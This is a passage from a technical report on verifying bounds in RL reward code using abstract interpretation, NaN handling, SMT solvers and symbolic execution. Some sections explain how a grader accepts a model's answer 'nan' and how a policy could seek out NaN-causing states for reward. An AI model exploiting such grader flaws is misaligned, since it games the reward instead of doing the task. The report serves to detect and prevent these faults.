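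Blanchet and colleagues started with an earlier, more general analyser, which gave 1,200 false alarms on a program of 132,000 lines. To refine it, they chose a program of the same family that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms back to the point where the analysis had lost precision, then improved a rule, adjusted the widening or added a domain. A single improvement often removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms. In the end 11 were left, or 3 on some versions of the program.

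One of the new domains deals with digital filters, which are common in control software. Such a filter computes its next value from its last two,

X′ = aX − bY + t

where Y is the value before X and t is a new input. Intervals and octagons give no bound at all for this code inside a loop. The new domain tracks an ellipse instead, the condition X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, apart from rounding, the filter never leaves the ellipse if 0 < b < 1, a² < 4b and k is at least (T/(1 − √b))², where T is the largest size of t. For a = 1.5, b = 0.7 and T = 1, this keeps X below about 13.8 in size. A general-purpose tool has no reason to look for ellipses, but the authors had seen that this family of programs was full of filters.

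A single octagon over all 10,000 of the program's global variables would have been too slow, so the analyser built 2,600 small ones with about four variables each. Only 400 of them improved the result. Using just those in later runs cut the time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes.

In *Astrée*, Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris describe what the tool of that name required of its users. Their program had about 200,000 lines, each run took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. Many came from one macro that made the computed range of its input about 200 times wider, and the effect multiplied when one copy fed another. No existing setting helped, so Astrée's developers added an option that applied widening half as often, which left 327 alarms. The engineers had to examine every alarm, partly because one can hide another. After a warning, Astrée assumes the program stops if the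 error occurs, so it does not report what might go wrong afterwards.

Astrée does much worse outside its intended family of programs. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) states that it accepts a large class of C programs but cannot analyse most of them precisely and efficiently. AstréeA, an extension for software that runs several processes at once, had to analyse 1.6 million lines of Airbus code. After four years it could analyse the whole program, but with many alarms, according to *INS*, a project summary from France's national research agency (ANR). Miné and Delmas, however, report few false alarms from AstréeA in a variety of case studies.

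Arthaud reports that IKOS, with less tailoring, gave warnings on an average of 1.31% of checks on the flight software of BioSentinel, a small NASA spacecraft, and found about 17 real bugs. The warning rate varied from 0% to 9.56% between parts of the software. The NASA team had first written about 1,200 lines to model the framework underneath the software.

### Whether reward code is a narrow enough family

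In some ways, simulator rewards are better suited to abstract interpretation than flight software. They are short, and most are weighted sums of a few kinds of term, such as squared errors, thresholds and clamps. A tool can bound each term separately and add the results, as in the example. École Normale Supérieure estimates that general-purpose analysers raise false alarms on 10–20% of a program's basic operations. For a program with 100,000 operations, that means 10,000–20,000 false alarms, too many to check by hand. A reward function with 40 operations would produce four to eight, which the designer could read through in one sitting.

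On the other hand, a tool generates most of Airbus's code from block diagrams, so the same patterns recur. People and language models write reward code in many styles, and each project has its own reward terms. Researchers have tried an interval layer on generated reward programs, but analyzers for reward code have had far less refinement than Astrée, which was refined for years on one company's software.

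A published reward formula shows the kind of rule that would be missing. Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Cube*, trained a small language model to choose how to split hard logic problems into easier ones. They score a choice by

R = log(1 + ε + u + e) / log(1 + ε + u + e + d + c)

Here u and e count the variables and clauses that the choice eliminates, d and c count the decisions and conflicts in a short run of a solver, and ε is a small positive constant. The reward is never above 1, because the denominator contains every term in the numerator and more, and the paper includes a proof. Interval analysis does not find this bound. If each count can be anything from 0 to 1,000 and ε is 0.01, the largest numerator is log 2001.01 and the smallest denominator is log 1.01, so interval analysis gives an upper bound of about 764.

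An octagon could record that the first sum is no larger than the second. The tool would also need two rules that are easy to add, one that logarithms preserve this order and another that a positive number divided by a larger one is at most 1. Rewards that divide a quantity by a larger total that includes it are common enough to justify the effort, but someone has to notice the pattern first, as the Astrée team did with filters.

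Interval analysis adds little for many graders of language model output, because they return only 0 or 1. Their range is obvious, and their faults are in which answers they score as 1. Intervals are more useful for graders that combine several scores in a formula.

A bound on the reward for one step does not bound the total reward a policy collects. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) bounds a policy's total reward when someone tampers with its observations. In its two-step example, the state starts at 1, the policy's action equals the state it observes, and the observation may be off by up to 0.5. The reward at each step is the state plus the action, and the action is then added to the state. The first reward lies in [1.5, 2.5]. The next state also lies in [1.5, 2.5], so its observation lies in [1, 3]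 and the second reward lies in [2.5, 5.5]. The total, averaged over the environment's random noise, therefore lies in [4, 8]. For simulated robots, the method must learn a model of the physics from data, so its guarantee holds only with high probability.

### Python, NumPy and PyTorch

Astrée and IKOS analyse C and related languages, but reward code is usually written in Python. The most developed sound analyser for Python is Mopsa, an open-source tool from Antoine Miné's group at Sorbonne University. It uses the same kinds of domain as Astrée and IKOS. Its developers have extended it to analyse Python programs together with their C modules, but those modules were small compared with NumPy or PyTorch. Much of PyTorch is also C++ and GPU code, which Mopsa does not analyse.

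Native code is the main obstacle, because a call to `torch.exp` immediately leaves Python. An analyser can continue only if it has a model of the function, a short substitute that covers everything the function might do. Delmas and Souyris modelled sine and cosine for Astrée as functions that each return some number between −1 and 1. A model of the exponential would return the interval [eᵃ, eᵇ] for the input interval [a, b].

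Without a model of a called function, the tool either assumes that any result is possible, which causes false alarms, or assumes that the call is harmless, which may be wrong. Arthaud lists the assumptions that IKOS makes about unknown functions, including that they do not change global variables or call back into the user's program. If an unknown function does either, the analysis is no longer sound. Similarly, if a reward program calls a native function that overwrites part of a NumPy array in place, a tool that assumes the call is harmless would keep using the array's old range.

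Python also determines what an operation does only when the program runs. If v is a tensor, 2*v doubles every entry, but if v is a list, it repeats the list. Tensor shapes matter too, because PyTorch expands tensors of different shapes to fit each other. Adding a tensor of shape (4096) to one of shape (4096, 1) produces about 17 million entries. A later sum over one dimension then adds 4,096 numbers instead of one, so a bound of 9 that holds for each entry is wrong for the reward.

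Bound propagation avoids several of these problems. The tool records the tensor operations a program carries out, rather than reading its Python source, and applies an interval rule or a more precise one to each. Researchers developed these methods for neural networks, and the PyTorch library auto_LiRPA makes them available for general computations. They suit reward code because many networks rely on max(x, 0), the same kind of clamp that designers put in rewards.

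Urban's example is a small network with two outputs, where the tool has to prove that the first is always larger than the second. Plain intervals give [0, 10] and [−4, 4], which overlap, so the tool raises a false alarm. When the tool keeps each intermediate value as a linear formula over the inputs, as a zonotope does, the ranges shrink to [2, 8] and [−1, 1], and the proof succeeds. This method fails on a longer network because it loses the formula at a clamp whose input may be positive or negative. DeepPoly, which keeps one linear formula below each value and one above it, succeeds there.

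The tool needs only one interval per quantity, even when a simulator runs thousands of robots in parallel, as long as the reward function treats every robot alike. Blanchet and colleagues use a single description for a whole array when only the range of its contents matters.

When an ordinary Python `if` depends on a reward input, recording the operations of one run captures only the branch taken, so the bounds don't cover the other branch. The tool has to reject such code, or the programmer has to replace the `if` with a tensor operation that computes both sides, such as `torch.where`.

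### The range that Gym let designers declare

Every Gym environment had an attribute for the property these analyses need. It was called `reward_range` and held the smallest and largest possible reward, with a default of minus infinity to infinity. Some environments set it, such as the grid game FrozenLake, which declared 0 to 1.

Gym never checked rewards against the declared range. A wrapper, an extra layer of code around an environment, kept the inner environment's range unless the wrapper's author changed it. A wrapper that multiplied rewards by 10 could therefore have the wrong declared range without causing an error. Gymnasium removed the range attribute in version 1.0.0.

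## Division by zero, overflow and NaN in reward code

Under IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, a reward formula that looks finite on paper can return infinity or NaN ("not a number"). Operations with no meaningful answer, such as 0/0, return NaN. NaN is neither above nor below any number, so no declared range contains it.

### How a finite formula fails

In the example program, the closeness term 0.1/d is infinite at d = 0, and small changes to it can give NaN instead. If the designer uses closeness as a potential, Φ = 0.1/d, and rewards each move with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), a robot that stands exactly on the goal for two consecutive steps gets infinity minus infinity, which is NaN. If the designer tries to switch the term off at the goal by writing `(d > 0).float() * (0.1/d)`, the result at d = 0 is 0 times infinity, which is also NaN.

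| Operation on 32-bit tensors | Result | How a reward gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/0 | infinity | the distance to the goal reaches zero |
| 0/0 | NaN | progress as a share of a distance that is already zero |
| ∞ − ∞ or 0 × ∞ | NaN | a difference or a mask applied to an infinite term |
| exp(x) for x above about 88.7 | infinity | a missing minus sign in exp(−error²) |
| arccos(x) for x just above 1 | NaN | the angle between two aligned directions |
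| √x for x just below 0 | NaN | √(1 − c²) with a cosine c just above 1 |

In 32-bit floating point, exp(x) overflows to infinity when x exceeds about 88.7, the natural logarithm of the largest finite value, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Robot rewards often contain a term such as exp(−error²/σ²), which never exceeds 1. If the minus sign is missing and σ = 0.5, the term becomes infinite once the error passes about 4.7.

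The faults in the last two rows come from rounding. The cosine of the angle between two parallel directions is 1, but a computer may return the next 32-bit number, about 1.00000012, which has no arccosine. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier reports of cosine similarities above 1. A reward based on this angle can therefore fail when the robot is perfectly aligned with its target. Clamping the cosine to between −1 and 1 before taking the arccosine removes the fault.

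The same formula can raise an error or silently return infinity or NaN, depending on the type of its inputs. Plain Python raises an error for division by zero, `math.exp(1000)` and `math.sqrt(-1)`, but 1e308 × 10 silently gives infinity. *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a page in the manual of the widely used reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, is slightly too pessimistic in saying that Python raises an error only for division by zero. NumPy prints a warning and continues. It can be set to raise an error instead, but only where the bad value first arises, so adding 1 to an existing NaN raises nothing. PyTorch tensors give neither a warning nor an error by default. A reward function that crashes in a test with plain numbers may therefore run without an error on PyTorch tensors for thousands of simulated robots.

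### Guards that let NaN through

When either side is NaN, the comparisons <, >, ≤, ≥ and = are all false. The line `if reward > 10: reward = 10` therefore leaves a NaN unchanged. For ordinary numbers, `assert reward <= 10` and `assert not reward > 10` are equivalent, but on a NaN the first correctly fails and the second passes. A threshold can also hide a NaN. If the physics simulation fails and the height z is NaN, the example's term `(z > 0.8).float()` returns an ordinary 0.

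Clipping doesn't help, because NumPy's `clip` and PyTorch's `clamp` both return NaN for NaN. With Python's own functions, the result depends on the order of the arguments. `max` keeps its first argument unless a later one is larger, so `max(0.0, nan)` is 0.0 and `max(nan, 0.0)` is NaN. Three ways of limiting a reward r to between −10 and 10 give three different results when r is NaN:

| Code | Result |
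|---|---|
| `max(min(r, 10.0), -10.0)` | NaN |
| `min(10.0, max(-10.0, r))` | −10 |
| `max(-10.0, min(10.0, r))` | 10 |

The last version gives the highest possible reward for a failed calculation.

Ordered comparisons with NaN are always false, which can make a grader accept a wrong answer. Suppose a grader converts the model's answer to a number x, returns 0 if `abs(x - 42) > 0.01`, and otherwise returns 1. Python's `float` accepts the text "nan", so a model that answers "nan" gets full reward. A grader that returned 1 only when `abs(x - 42) <= 0.01` would reject that answer.

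mbronzi-saifh (2026), in *NaN metrics affect reward (even with weight=0.0)*, reported a related fault in verifiers, a library from Prime Intellect for building graders. The library lets users add a metric, a score with weight 0 that it logs but that should not affect the reward. It calculated the reward by multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. Since 0 × NaN is NaN, a metric that returned NaN for a malformed answer, meaning "leave this one out", made the whole reward NaN. The reporter proposed skipping terms with weight 0. A maintainer preferred to raise an error, because other code expects every metric to be a number.

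### From one reward to the whole network

Stable-Baselines3 has an optional step that rescales rewards, in which one bad reward can corrupt all the others. Its source code for *vec_normalize* keeps a running return, R ← γR + r, for each copy of the environment and tracks the variance of R across all copies. It divides every reward by the square root of this variance, plus a tiny constant, and clips the result to between −10 and 10.

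Suppose one copy out of 4,096 produces a NaN reward. Its R becomes NaN, so the variance becomes NaN, and the division turns the rewards of all 4,096 copies into NaN. An infinite reward has the same effect, because the variance calculation subtracts an infinite mean from an infinite return. Clipping alone would reduce infinity to 10, but the code updates the variance first.

The variance never recovers. An older wrapper in Gymnasium that does the same job contains the update rule for the mean:

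new mean = mean + (batch mean − mean) · m/(n + m)

Here m is the number of new values and n the number of earlier ones. If the old mean is NaN, every later mean is too, and the same is true of the variance. Stable-Baselines3 resets R to 0 when an episode ends, which clears any NaN in R. The Gymnasium wrapper multiplies R by 0 instead, so a NaN remains.

A very large finite reward does damage that no NaN check detects. Suppose the standard deviation of R has been 100 over a million values, and one robot gets within 10⁻⁷ of the goal and receives a reward of a million. Its R jumps to about a million and then shrinks by 1% per step. If the episode continues for a few hundred steps, the standard deviation rises to about 7,100, and normalization makes every ordinary reward about 70 times smaller than before.

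Even without this rescaling, a single NaN reaches the network's weights. A common training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a policy together with a value network that predicts returns. In Stable-Baselines3's source code for *ppo*, each update goes through these steps:

1. The code takes a batch of 64 recorded steps, by default, and rescales their advantages, which measure how much better each action turned out than predicted. Rescaling uses the batch's mean, so one NaN makes all 64 NaN.
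2. It calculates the value loss, the mean squared difference between predicted and actual returns. One NaN return makes this loss NaN.
3. It adds the losses together and calculates the gradient, which is then NaN as well.
4. It limits the size of the gradient by multiplying every part by one common factor. That factor is NaN, so any part that was still finite becomes NaN.
5. The optimiser changes the weights by an amount based on this gradient.

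None of these steps checks for finite values. With the default settings and one environment, an update covers 2,048 recorded steps in batches of 64, so one non-finite reward corrupts the network within 32 weight changes. An optional early stop halts the update if the policy has changed by more than a set limit, but it doesn't trigger when the measured change is NaN, because NaN > limit is always false.

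The eventual error message may contain no clue to the cause. According to mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting*, a typical one is "normal expects all elements of std >= 0.0". The code that draws random actions raises this error after NaN values in the simulated physics have reached the policy network.

### Checks during training

Stable-Baselines3's VecCheckNan wrapper checks actions, observations and rewards at every step. When it finds NaN or infinity, it reports whether the value came from the environment or the model, together with the last action or observation. By default, according to the *vec_check_nan* source code, the wrapper warns once and then stops checking, so users who want training to stop must set `raise_exception=True`. It also ignores finite values, so it does not flag a reward of a million.

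mjlab's guard inspects the simulator instead of the reward. mjlab's *NaN Guard* describes a tool, off by default, that keeps the last 100 simulation states and checks positions, velocities, accelerations and sensor data after each step. At the first NaN or infinity it saves the recent states of up to five affected robots, along with the physics model, and then stops looking. The saved states are useful because mjlab's physics engine may give slightly different results for identical inputs, so a second run with the same seed may not reproduce the fault. The guard would miss the division by zero in the example, where every simulator value is finite and only the reward is infinite.

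Instead of stopping when a robot's state contains NaN, a program can end that robot's episode and continue training. mjlab offers this as "a band-aid, not a cure". If the physics fails whenever a robot grasps an object, the episode always ends before the robot receives the reward for grasping, so the policy never learns to grasp. If every reward term is a penalty, replacing a NaN reward with 0 gives the agent the best possible reward, so it would gain by seeking out the states that cause NaN.

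Training code can also check the loss. The code in the Kempner Institute's *NaN detection* tests the loss on each graphics processor and shares the result with the others, which adds four bytes of communication per step. The check identifies the training step that went wrong, but not the reward term.

These checks cover only the steps that training visits. An older environment checker in Stable Baselines, the predecessor of Stable-Baselines3, tried only ten random actions. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 random steps, ten steps have about a 0.1% chance of hitting it. On the steps that training does visit, the check `(reward.abs() <= 10).all()`, placed before any rescaling, catches more than a search for NaN because it also fails for infinity and for finite rewards outside the bound.

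### Tools that search before training

*Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents RANUM, a tool for neural networks that combines a sound analysis with a search for failing inputs. RANUM treats a network as a graph of tensor operations. It first calculates an interval for each operation's input and flags the operation if that interval overlaps a forbidden range, such as zero for a logarithm.

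In the RANUM paper's example, a small classifier has inputs, weights and biases between −10 and 10, and the intervals of possible scores grow to between −210 and 210. A softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and a logarithm is applied to the result. Mathematically, a softmax never returns 0, but in 32-bit arithmetic its interval is [0, 1], so RANUM flags the logarithm.

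It then looks for an input that causes the failure. It tries 100 random samples and, if none fails, improves the most promising one by following gradients. For the classifier, it found scores of about 101 and −101. The smaller probability should be about 10⁻⁸⁸, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the softmax returns exactly 0 and the logarithm fails.

Li and colleagues tested RANUM on 63 real programs with 79 known defects. Its analysis flagged all 79, taking under three seconds per case, while an earlier tool, DEBAR, flagged 48. Every program had at least one defect, so the test doesn't show how often the analysis raises false alarms on correct code. RANUM's search for failing inputs found one in all 790 runs, ten per defect.

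Those inputs included network weights that training might never produce. In a harder test, RANUM also had to find a training example that leads to such weights, and it succeeded in 733 of the 790 runs. It had trouble with six defects: four involved operations such as min, max and softmax, which give little or no gradient, and two were divisions that fail only when the divisor is almost zero. Reward code often uses clamps, thresholds and divisions by a distance, so a similar search may have trouble there.

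The Soft Assertion Fuzzer of Sharmin and colleagues targets functions whose safe inputs are hard to describe. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and looks for failures. The researchers listed 61 unstable functions but could work out by hand what makes a function fail in only 11 cases. They then ran each of 25 of the functions alone on many inputs and trained a small classifier to predict whether the function's inputs must rise, fall or stay the same to cause a failure.

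While the fuzzer runs a program, it passes the values that reach such a function to the classifier. The fuzzer then uses derivatives to convert the classifier's output into a change in the program's input. If the output was "up" at 10 and "down" at 100, the fuzzer next tries a value in between. The classifiers have a mediocre average F1 score of about 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Since the fuzzer runs the function to confirm each predicted failure, a wrongly predicted failure wastes time but produces no report.

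This confirmation also covers results that are finite but wrong. In one case, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gave 35 instead of 19 as the remainder of 1,933,053,808 divided by 53. Numbers of that size are 128 apart in this format, so the computer had stored a different number. In another, PyTorch replaced a vector length of 9.2 × 10⁻⁹ with its minimum of 10⁻⁸ and returned a cosine similarity of 0.84 instead of 0.91. A range check would accept both results.

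The fuzzer found all 79 defects in RANUM's benchmark. It also found 13 in 15 programs from GitHub, where five other tools, including RANUM, found 3 each. The researchers chose the GitHub programs by searching for functions such as `sqrt`, `exp` and softmax, so the result doesn't show how common these defects are in ordinary code. Developers had confirmed one of the 13. Another was in a tumour detector that missed tumours because its starting weights were badly chosen, which is closer to a training problem than an arithmetic one.

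Tools that search only for NaN and infinity would also miss most extreme rewards. The example's reward can exceed its bound of 10 when d is below 1/30, but 0.1/d becomes infinite only when d is below roughly 10⁻³⁹.

### Proofs about real numbers

An analysis that assumes exact arithmetic can be unsound for the code that runs. It would prove that the classifier's logarithm never receives 0 and that a cosine never exceeds 1, but floating-point rounding can make both happen. Similarly, the interval rule for clamping to [−10, 10] returns that interval for any input, but a NaN input passes through the clamp unchanged. A sound tool therefore has to record whether each value may be NaN, as well as its interval.

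The tool also has to allow for rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, a basic operation returns the exact result times (1 + e), where e is at most 2⁻²⁴ in size, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Results very close to zero need a tiny extra allowance. The tool widens the interval to cover this error after every operation. With max(d, 0.05), this raises the upper bound from 9 to at most 9.00001, so the proof that the reward never exceeds 10 still holds. A designer who set the limit at 9 would get a warning, even if the computed reward never exceeds 9.

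Subtraction can make small rounding errors matter much more. The earlier speed formula (x1 − x0)/dt, with a step of 0.05 seconds, gave a speed of at most 3. If the robot is 100,000 units from its starting point, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.008 apart. Rounding the two positions can change their difference by up to 0.008 and the speed by up to 0.16, so the sound bound is about 3.16. At 100 units, the error in speed is only about 0.00015. Some solvers avoid adding this margin by modelling 32-bit arithmetic exactly, which takes more computing time.

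## Finding extreme-reward inputs with symbolic execution and SMT solvers

When an interval analysis can't prove a bound, it gives the designer a warning but no input to try. Symbolic execution can supply such an input. The technique, which *Automatically Assessing Vulnerabilities Discovered by Compositional Analysis* (2018) credits to King, runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. If x holds the symbol χ, then after `y = x + 1`, y holds the formula χ + 1.

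*Floating-Point Symbolic Execution* (Liew, Schemmel and colleagues, 2017) describes how symbolic execution handles a branch. When the program reaches an `if` that depends on a symbol, the tool checks whether inputs can reach each side. If both are reachable, it follows each separately and records the condition that leads there. The conditions along one route form its path condition, and any input that satisfies them all sends the program down that route.

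The example reward program has one comparison, z > 0.8, and therefore two paths:

| Path condition | Reward on that path |
|---|---|
| z > 0.8 | 2v + 1 + 0.1/d − 0.01τ² |
| z ≤ 0.8 | 2v + 0.1/d − 0.01τ² |

For each path the tool writes one formula that combines the declared input range, the path condition and the violation it is looking for. For the upright robot, the formula requires all of these at once:

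- −3 ≤ v ≤ 3, 0 ≤ z ≤ 2, 0 < d ≤ 10 and −50 ≤ τ ≤ 50
- z > 0.8
- 2v + 1 + 0.1/d − 0.01τ² > 10

Any values that meet these conditions are a counterexample. With v = 3 and τ = 0, the last line becomes 7 + 0.1/d > 10, so d must be below 1/30, or about 0.033. At d = 0.02 the reward is 12. The other path, where the robot has fallen, also has counterexamples, but the robot must be closer to the goal, with d below 0.025. To find out whether the simulator can reach such a state, the tool would also have to execute the environment's dynamics symbolically.

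### What the solver returns

The tool passes each formula to an SMT solver. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". The solver searches for values that make a formula true, and the theories are its built-in rules for kinds of data such as real numbers, integers, arrays and text. The best-known one is Z3. Microsoft began work on it in 2006 with program verification and symbolic execution in mind, according to Microsoft's *The inner magic behind the Z3 theorem prover*. A solver gives one of three answers:

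- "Satisfiable" comes with a set of values, such as v = 3, z = 1, d = 0.02, τ = 0.
- "Unsatisfiable" means that no such values exist.
- "Unknown" means that the solver ran out of time or that its methods could not settle the formula.

Suppose the designer replaces d with max(d, 0.05) in the closeness term. The `max` adds a second branch, so there are now four paths:

| Path condition | Reward on that path | Largest possible value | Is a reward above 10 satisfiable? |
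|---|---|---|---|
| z > 0.8 and d < 0.05 | 2v + 3 − 0.01τ² | 9 | no |
| z > 0.8 and d ≥ 0.05 | 2v + 1 + 0.1/d − 0.01τ² | 9 | no |
| z ≤ 0.8 and d < 0.05 | 2v + 2 − 0.01τ² | 8 | no |
| z ≤ 0.8 and d ≥ 0.05 | 2v + 0.1/d − 0.01τ² | 8 | no |

The second row shows how a refutation works. Since v is at most 3 and τ² is never negative, a reward above 10 would require 0.1/d to be above 3, and so d to be below 1/30. This contradicts the path condition, which requires d to be at least 0.05. The four "unsatisfiable" results together cover every input in the declared range, so they prove the bound. Researchers have used solver proofs of this kind in an experiment with 174 generated reward programs.

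Unlike intervals, the formulas preserve the relationships between values. In tau*tau both factors are the same symbol, so the product can't be negative and the false alarm disappears. The reward function that returns 8 on arrival and 2v otherwise splits into two paths, one returning exactly 8 and the other at most 6.

Two details of the arithmetic can make these answers wrong for the code that runs. First, the standard input language for SMT solvers doesn't fix the result of division by zero, so the solver may use any number for 0.1/0. The formula above requires d > 0 because otherwise the solver could return d = 0 with a reward of 12, when the real tensor program returns infinity. Second, the formulas use exact real numbers, while the program rounds to 32 bits. In the guarded example, rounding adds at most 0.00001 to the reward, so the designer can ask about rewards above 9.99 instead of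 10. An "unsatisfiable" result then also rules out rewards above 10 in the 32-bit program.

### Solvers that return the maximum

A designer with no particular limit in mind can search for the largest possible reward. Optimising solvers such as νZ, which is part of Z3, and OptiMathSAT, an extension of the solver MathSAT, accept a quantity to maximise along with the formula. Roughly, the solver finds a solution, improves it as far as it can, then searches for a better one, and repeats this until none exists.

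The arrival reward shows the steps:

1. The solver finds a first solution, for example a robot that has not arrived and has v = 0, with a reward of 0.
2. It keeps the same branch and pushes v to its limit of 3, which gives a reward of 6.
3. It adds the condition that the reward exceed 6. Only the arrival branch can meet it, with a reward of 8.
4. It adds the condition that the reward exceed 8, and the formula becomes unsatisfiable. The maximum is 8.

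Step 2 is easy here because the reward on each branch is a linear formula, and the maximum of a linear formula within fixed limits lies at a corner. Each round rules out at least one combination of branches, so the search must end. The unguarded example program has no maximum reward, because the reward grows without limit as d approaches 0.

Squares and quotients weaken the guarantee because the solver may be unable to find the maximum reward on a branch. The designer can then use binary search, checking whether the reward can exceed a threshold and halving the range that contains the maximum with each query. In the guarded example, "above 5" is satisfiable, "above 10" is not, "above 7.5" is, and the search converges on 9. Twenty such queries narrow the range by a factor of about a million, provided the solver never returns "unknown".

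### A bonus behind one constant

Random testing would also find the fault in the unguarded example. If inputs are drawn uniformly from their declared ranges, about one in 1,400 gives a reward above 10, so ten thousand random inputs will almost certainly include one.

A fuzzer can easily miss a condition that only one value satisfies. In a 2025 course at the Korean university POSTECH, a program contained a bug that appeared only if its input equalled 0xdeadbeef. The students' fuzzer ran the program more than three million times and never reached the bug. If the fuzzer drew evenly from all 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, three million attempts had about a 0.07% chance of hitting the right one. Anyone who reads the line can see the right input at once, and a solver can get it from the path condition, which is that the input equals that constant.

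A developer might forget to delete a debugging line that adds 1,000 to the reward when a 32-bit task number equals 271,828,182. A billion random tests would have only about a one-in-five chance of triggering it. Interval analysis would report that the reward may exceed 1,000 but not which input causes this, whereas symbolic execution would return the task number.

Solvers succeed here because an equation such as "task = 271,828,182" is easy to solve. If the line instead compared a cryptographic hash of the model's answer with a constant, the solver would have to invert the hash and would fail, just as random testing does.

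### Too many paths

The number of paths can double with every branch. A reward that checks separately whether each of twelve joints is near its limit has 2¹² = 4,096 paths, and one that does so for thirty joints has more than a billion. This growth is called path explosion, and *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) names loops and function calls as its main sources. Each iteration of a loop adds another branch, so there may be infinitely many paths if the number of iterations depends on a symbolic value.

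The tool drops a path as soon as the solver finds that its conditions contradict each other. It can also avoid forking at small branches by writing a clamp or threshold into the formula as a single expression, such as "1 if z > 0.8, otherwise 0". This leaves one path and moves the case split into the solver. Reward terms are often clamps or thresholds, but a solver given thirty such expressions may still have to try many combinations.

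Symbolic execution is still weak on loops of unknown length. Interval analysis with widening proved a bound on a reward's running average that holds after any number of rounds. Symbolic execution can prove the same bound for 10 rounds or 100 by following the loop that far, but it never finishes when the number of rounds is unbounded, unless someone supplies a loop invariant.

### Exponentials, sines and approximate answers

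The example uses only polynomials and a quotient, which a solver can rewrite as a polynomial equation. Such formulas over the real numbers are decidable in principle, though the computation required can grow enormously with the number of variables. Formulas with sine are harder because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, so they can encode equations over the whole numbers, which no algorithm can solve in general. Robot rewards contain many exponentials, and those that use joint angles also contain sines and cosines.

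An analysis can treat exp as an unknown function constrained by a few facts, such as that exp(x) lies between 0 and 1 when x is at most 0. That is enough to prove that the term exp(−error²/σ²) never exceeds 1. However, a "satisfiable" answer may be spurious, because the solver can assign exp any value consistent with those facts.

The solver dReal accepts sines, exponentials and logarithms directly, but *Introspection Learning* (Serrano and Warren, 2019) explains that it is less exact as a result. An "unsatisfiable" result is correct, but a "satisfiable" one may be a false positive. dReal divides the input range into boxes, applies interval rules to each, discards the boxes where the formula can't hold and splits the others. It stops when no box remains, or when it finds one where the formula holds to within δ, a small tolerance set by the user.

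In the guarded example, the largest reward is exactly 9. With δ = 0.001, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for the query "above 10", which proves that no input gets a reward above 10. It returns "satisfiable" for "above 9", because an upright robot at full speed with no torque and d = 0.05 gets 9, which is above 8.999. A smaller δ would not help, since 9 exceeds 9 − δ for every positive δ. Running the reward program on the returned input shows whether its reward is actually above 9.

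Serrano and Warren used dReal on policies instead of rewards. They trained small neural networks to land a simulated spacecraft, then searched for states in which the spacecraft is already outside the landing zone and the network would move it further away. They note that running the network once on the returned state easily detects a spurious answer, but that the solver does not guarantee the policy would ever reach such a state.

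A third approach, concolic execution, combines symbolic and concrete execution. The tool runs the program on an ordinary input and records the path condition. It then negates one of the recorded conditions and solves for an input that takes the other side of that branch. When the solver can't express an operation, the tool uses the value from the concrete run. If a reward contains exp(−error²) and the current run has error = 0.5, the tool can fix that term at 0.78 and solve for the remaining inputs. The search then no longer covers other values of error, so finding no violation doesn't prove that none exists. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey, calls constraint solving the primary bottleneck of symbolic execution and recommends concolic execution to ease it.

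### Exact floating point and KLEE

A solver that treats floating-point values as real numbers misses faults that occur only in floating-point arithmetic. For example, the earlier grader accepts "nan" because it rejects an answer only if `abs(x - 42) > 0.01`. Such a solver would prove that every accepted x is within 0.01 of 42.

A solver can model floating-point arithmetic exactly by representing each number as its 32 or 64 bits and each operation as logic on those bits. *Indexing Operators to Extend the Reach of Symbolic Execution* (2018) reports that this method, known as bit-blasting, needs a huge number of variables and does not scale to large programs.

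The best measurements come from KLEE, a widely used symbolic executor for C programs. KLEE normally avoids the problem by replacing a symbolic floating-point expression with one concrete value. On the example reward, it would pick one speed and one distance, so even exploring both paths would leave almost every possible reward unchecked.

Liew and colleagues compared two extensions that add exact floating-point reasoning to KLEE, which teams at Imperial College London and RWTH Aachen had built independently. Each team wrote 43 test programs, and both tools ran on all 86. The programs contained 49 known bugs. Each tool found 33, 32 of which both found, and neither reported a false positive. Of the 52 programs without bugs, one tool fully explored 35 and the other 38. About a quarter of the programs hit the time limit of one hour per phase.

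These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the teams had chosen programs with few floating-point operations and few symbolic inputs. The paper calls larger numeric applications infeasible. A reward function with a dozen operations is closer in size to the test programs than to those applications. The tools also exposed mistakes by the benchmark authors, who had forgotten that adding infinities can produce NaN. The NaN then broke a sorting routine.

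The tools spent most of their running time in the solver, and solver time depended heavily on how they formulated their queries. After the researchers switched to a more suitable way of calling Z3, the Aachen tool became slightly faster and the Imperial tool much faster.

*Mixed Fixed-Point and Floating-Point Symbolic Execution* (Hughes, Schemmel and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise that approximates floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones while solving, then runs the program with full accuracy.

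| Version of KLEE | Floating-point values while solving | Branches covered | Minutes | Real bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainline | one concrete value | 688 | 37 | 1 |
| Mixed | fixed-point approximation | 1,420 | 219 | 11 |
| Floating-point extension | exact | 1,564 | 784 | 20 |

The approximation took about 28% as long as the exact version and found about half the bugs. Mainline KLEE, the version a new user would install, found almost none. As of April 2024, it still replaced floating-point expressions with single values. Version 3.1, released on 29 February 2024, mainly changed memory handling and the record of explored paths (KLEE, 2024).

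Another line of work replaces exact solving with search. JFS, a prototype described in the thesis *Symbolic execution of verification languages and floating-point code* (2017), uses fuzzing to look for solutions to floating-point formulas. It can find a counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### CrossHair and Python reward code

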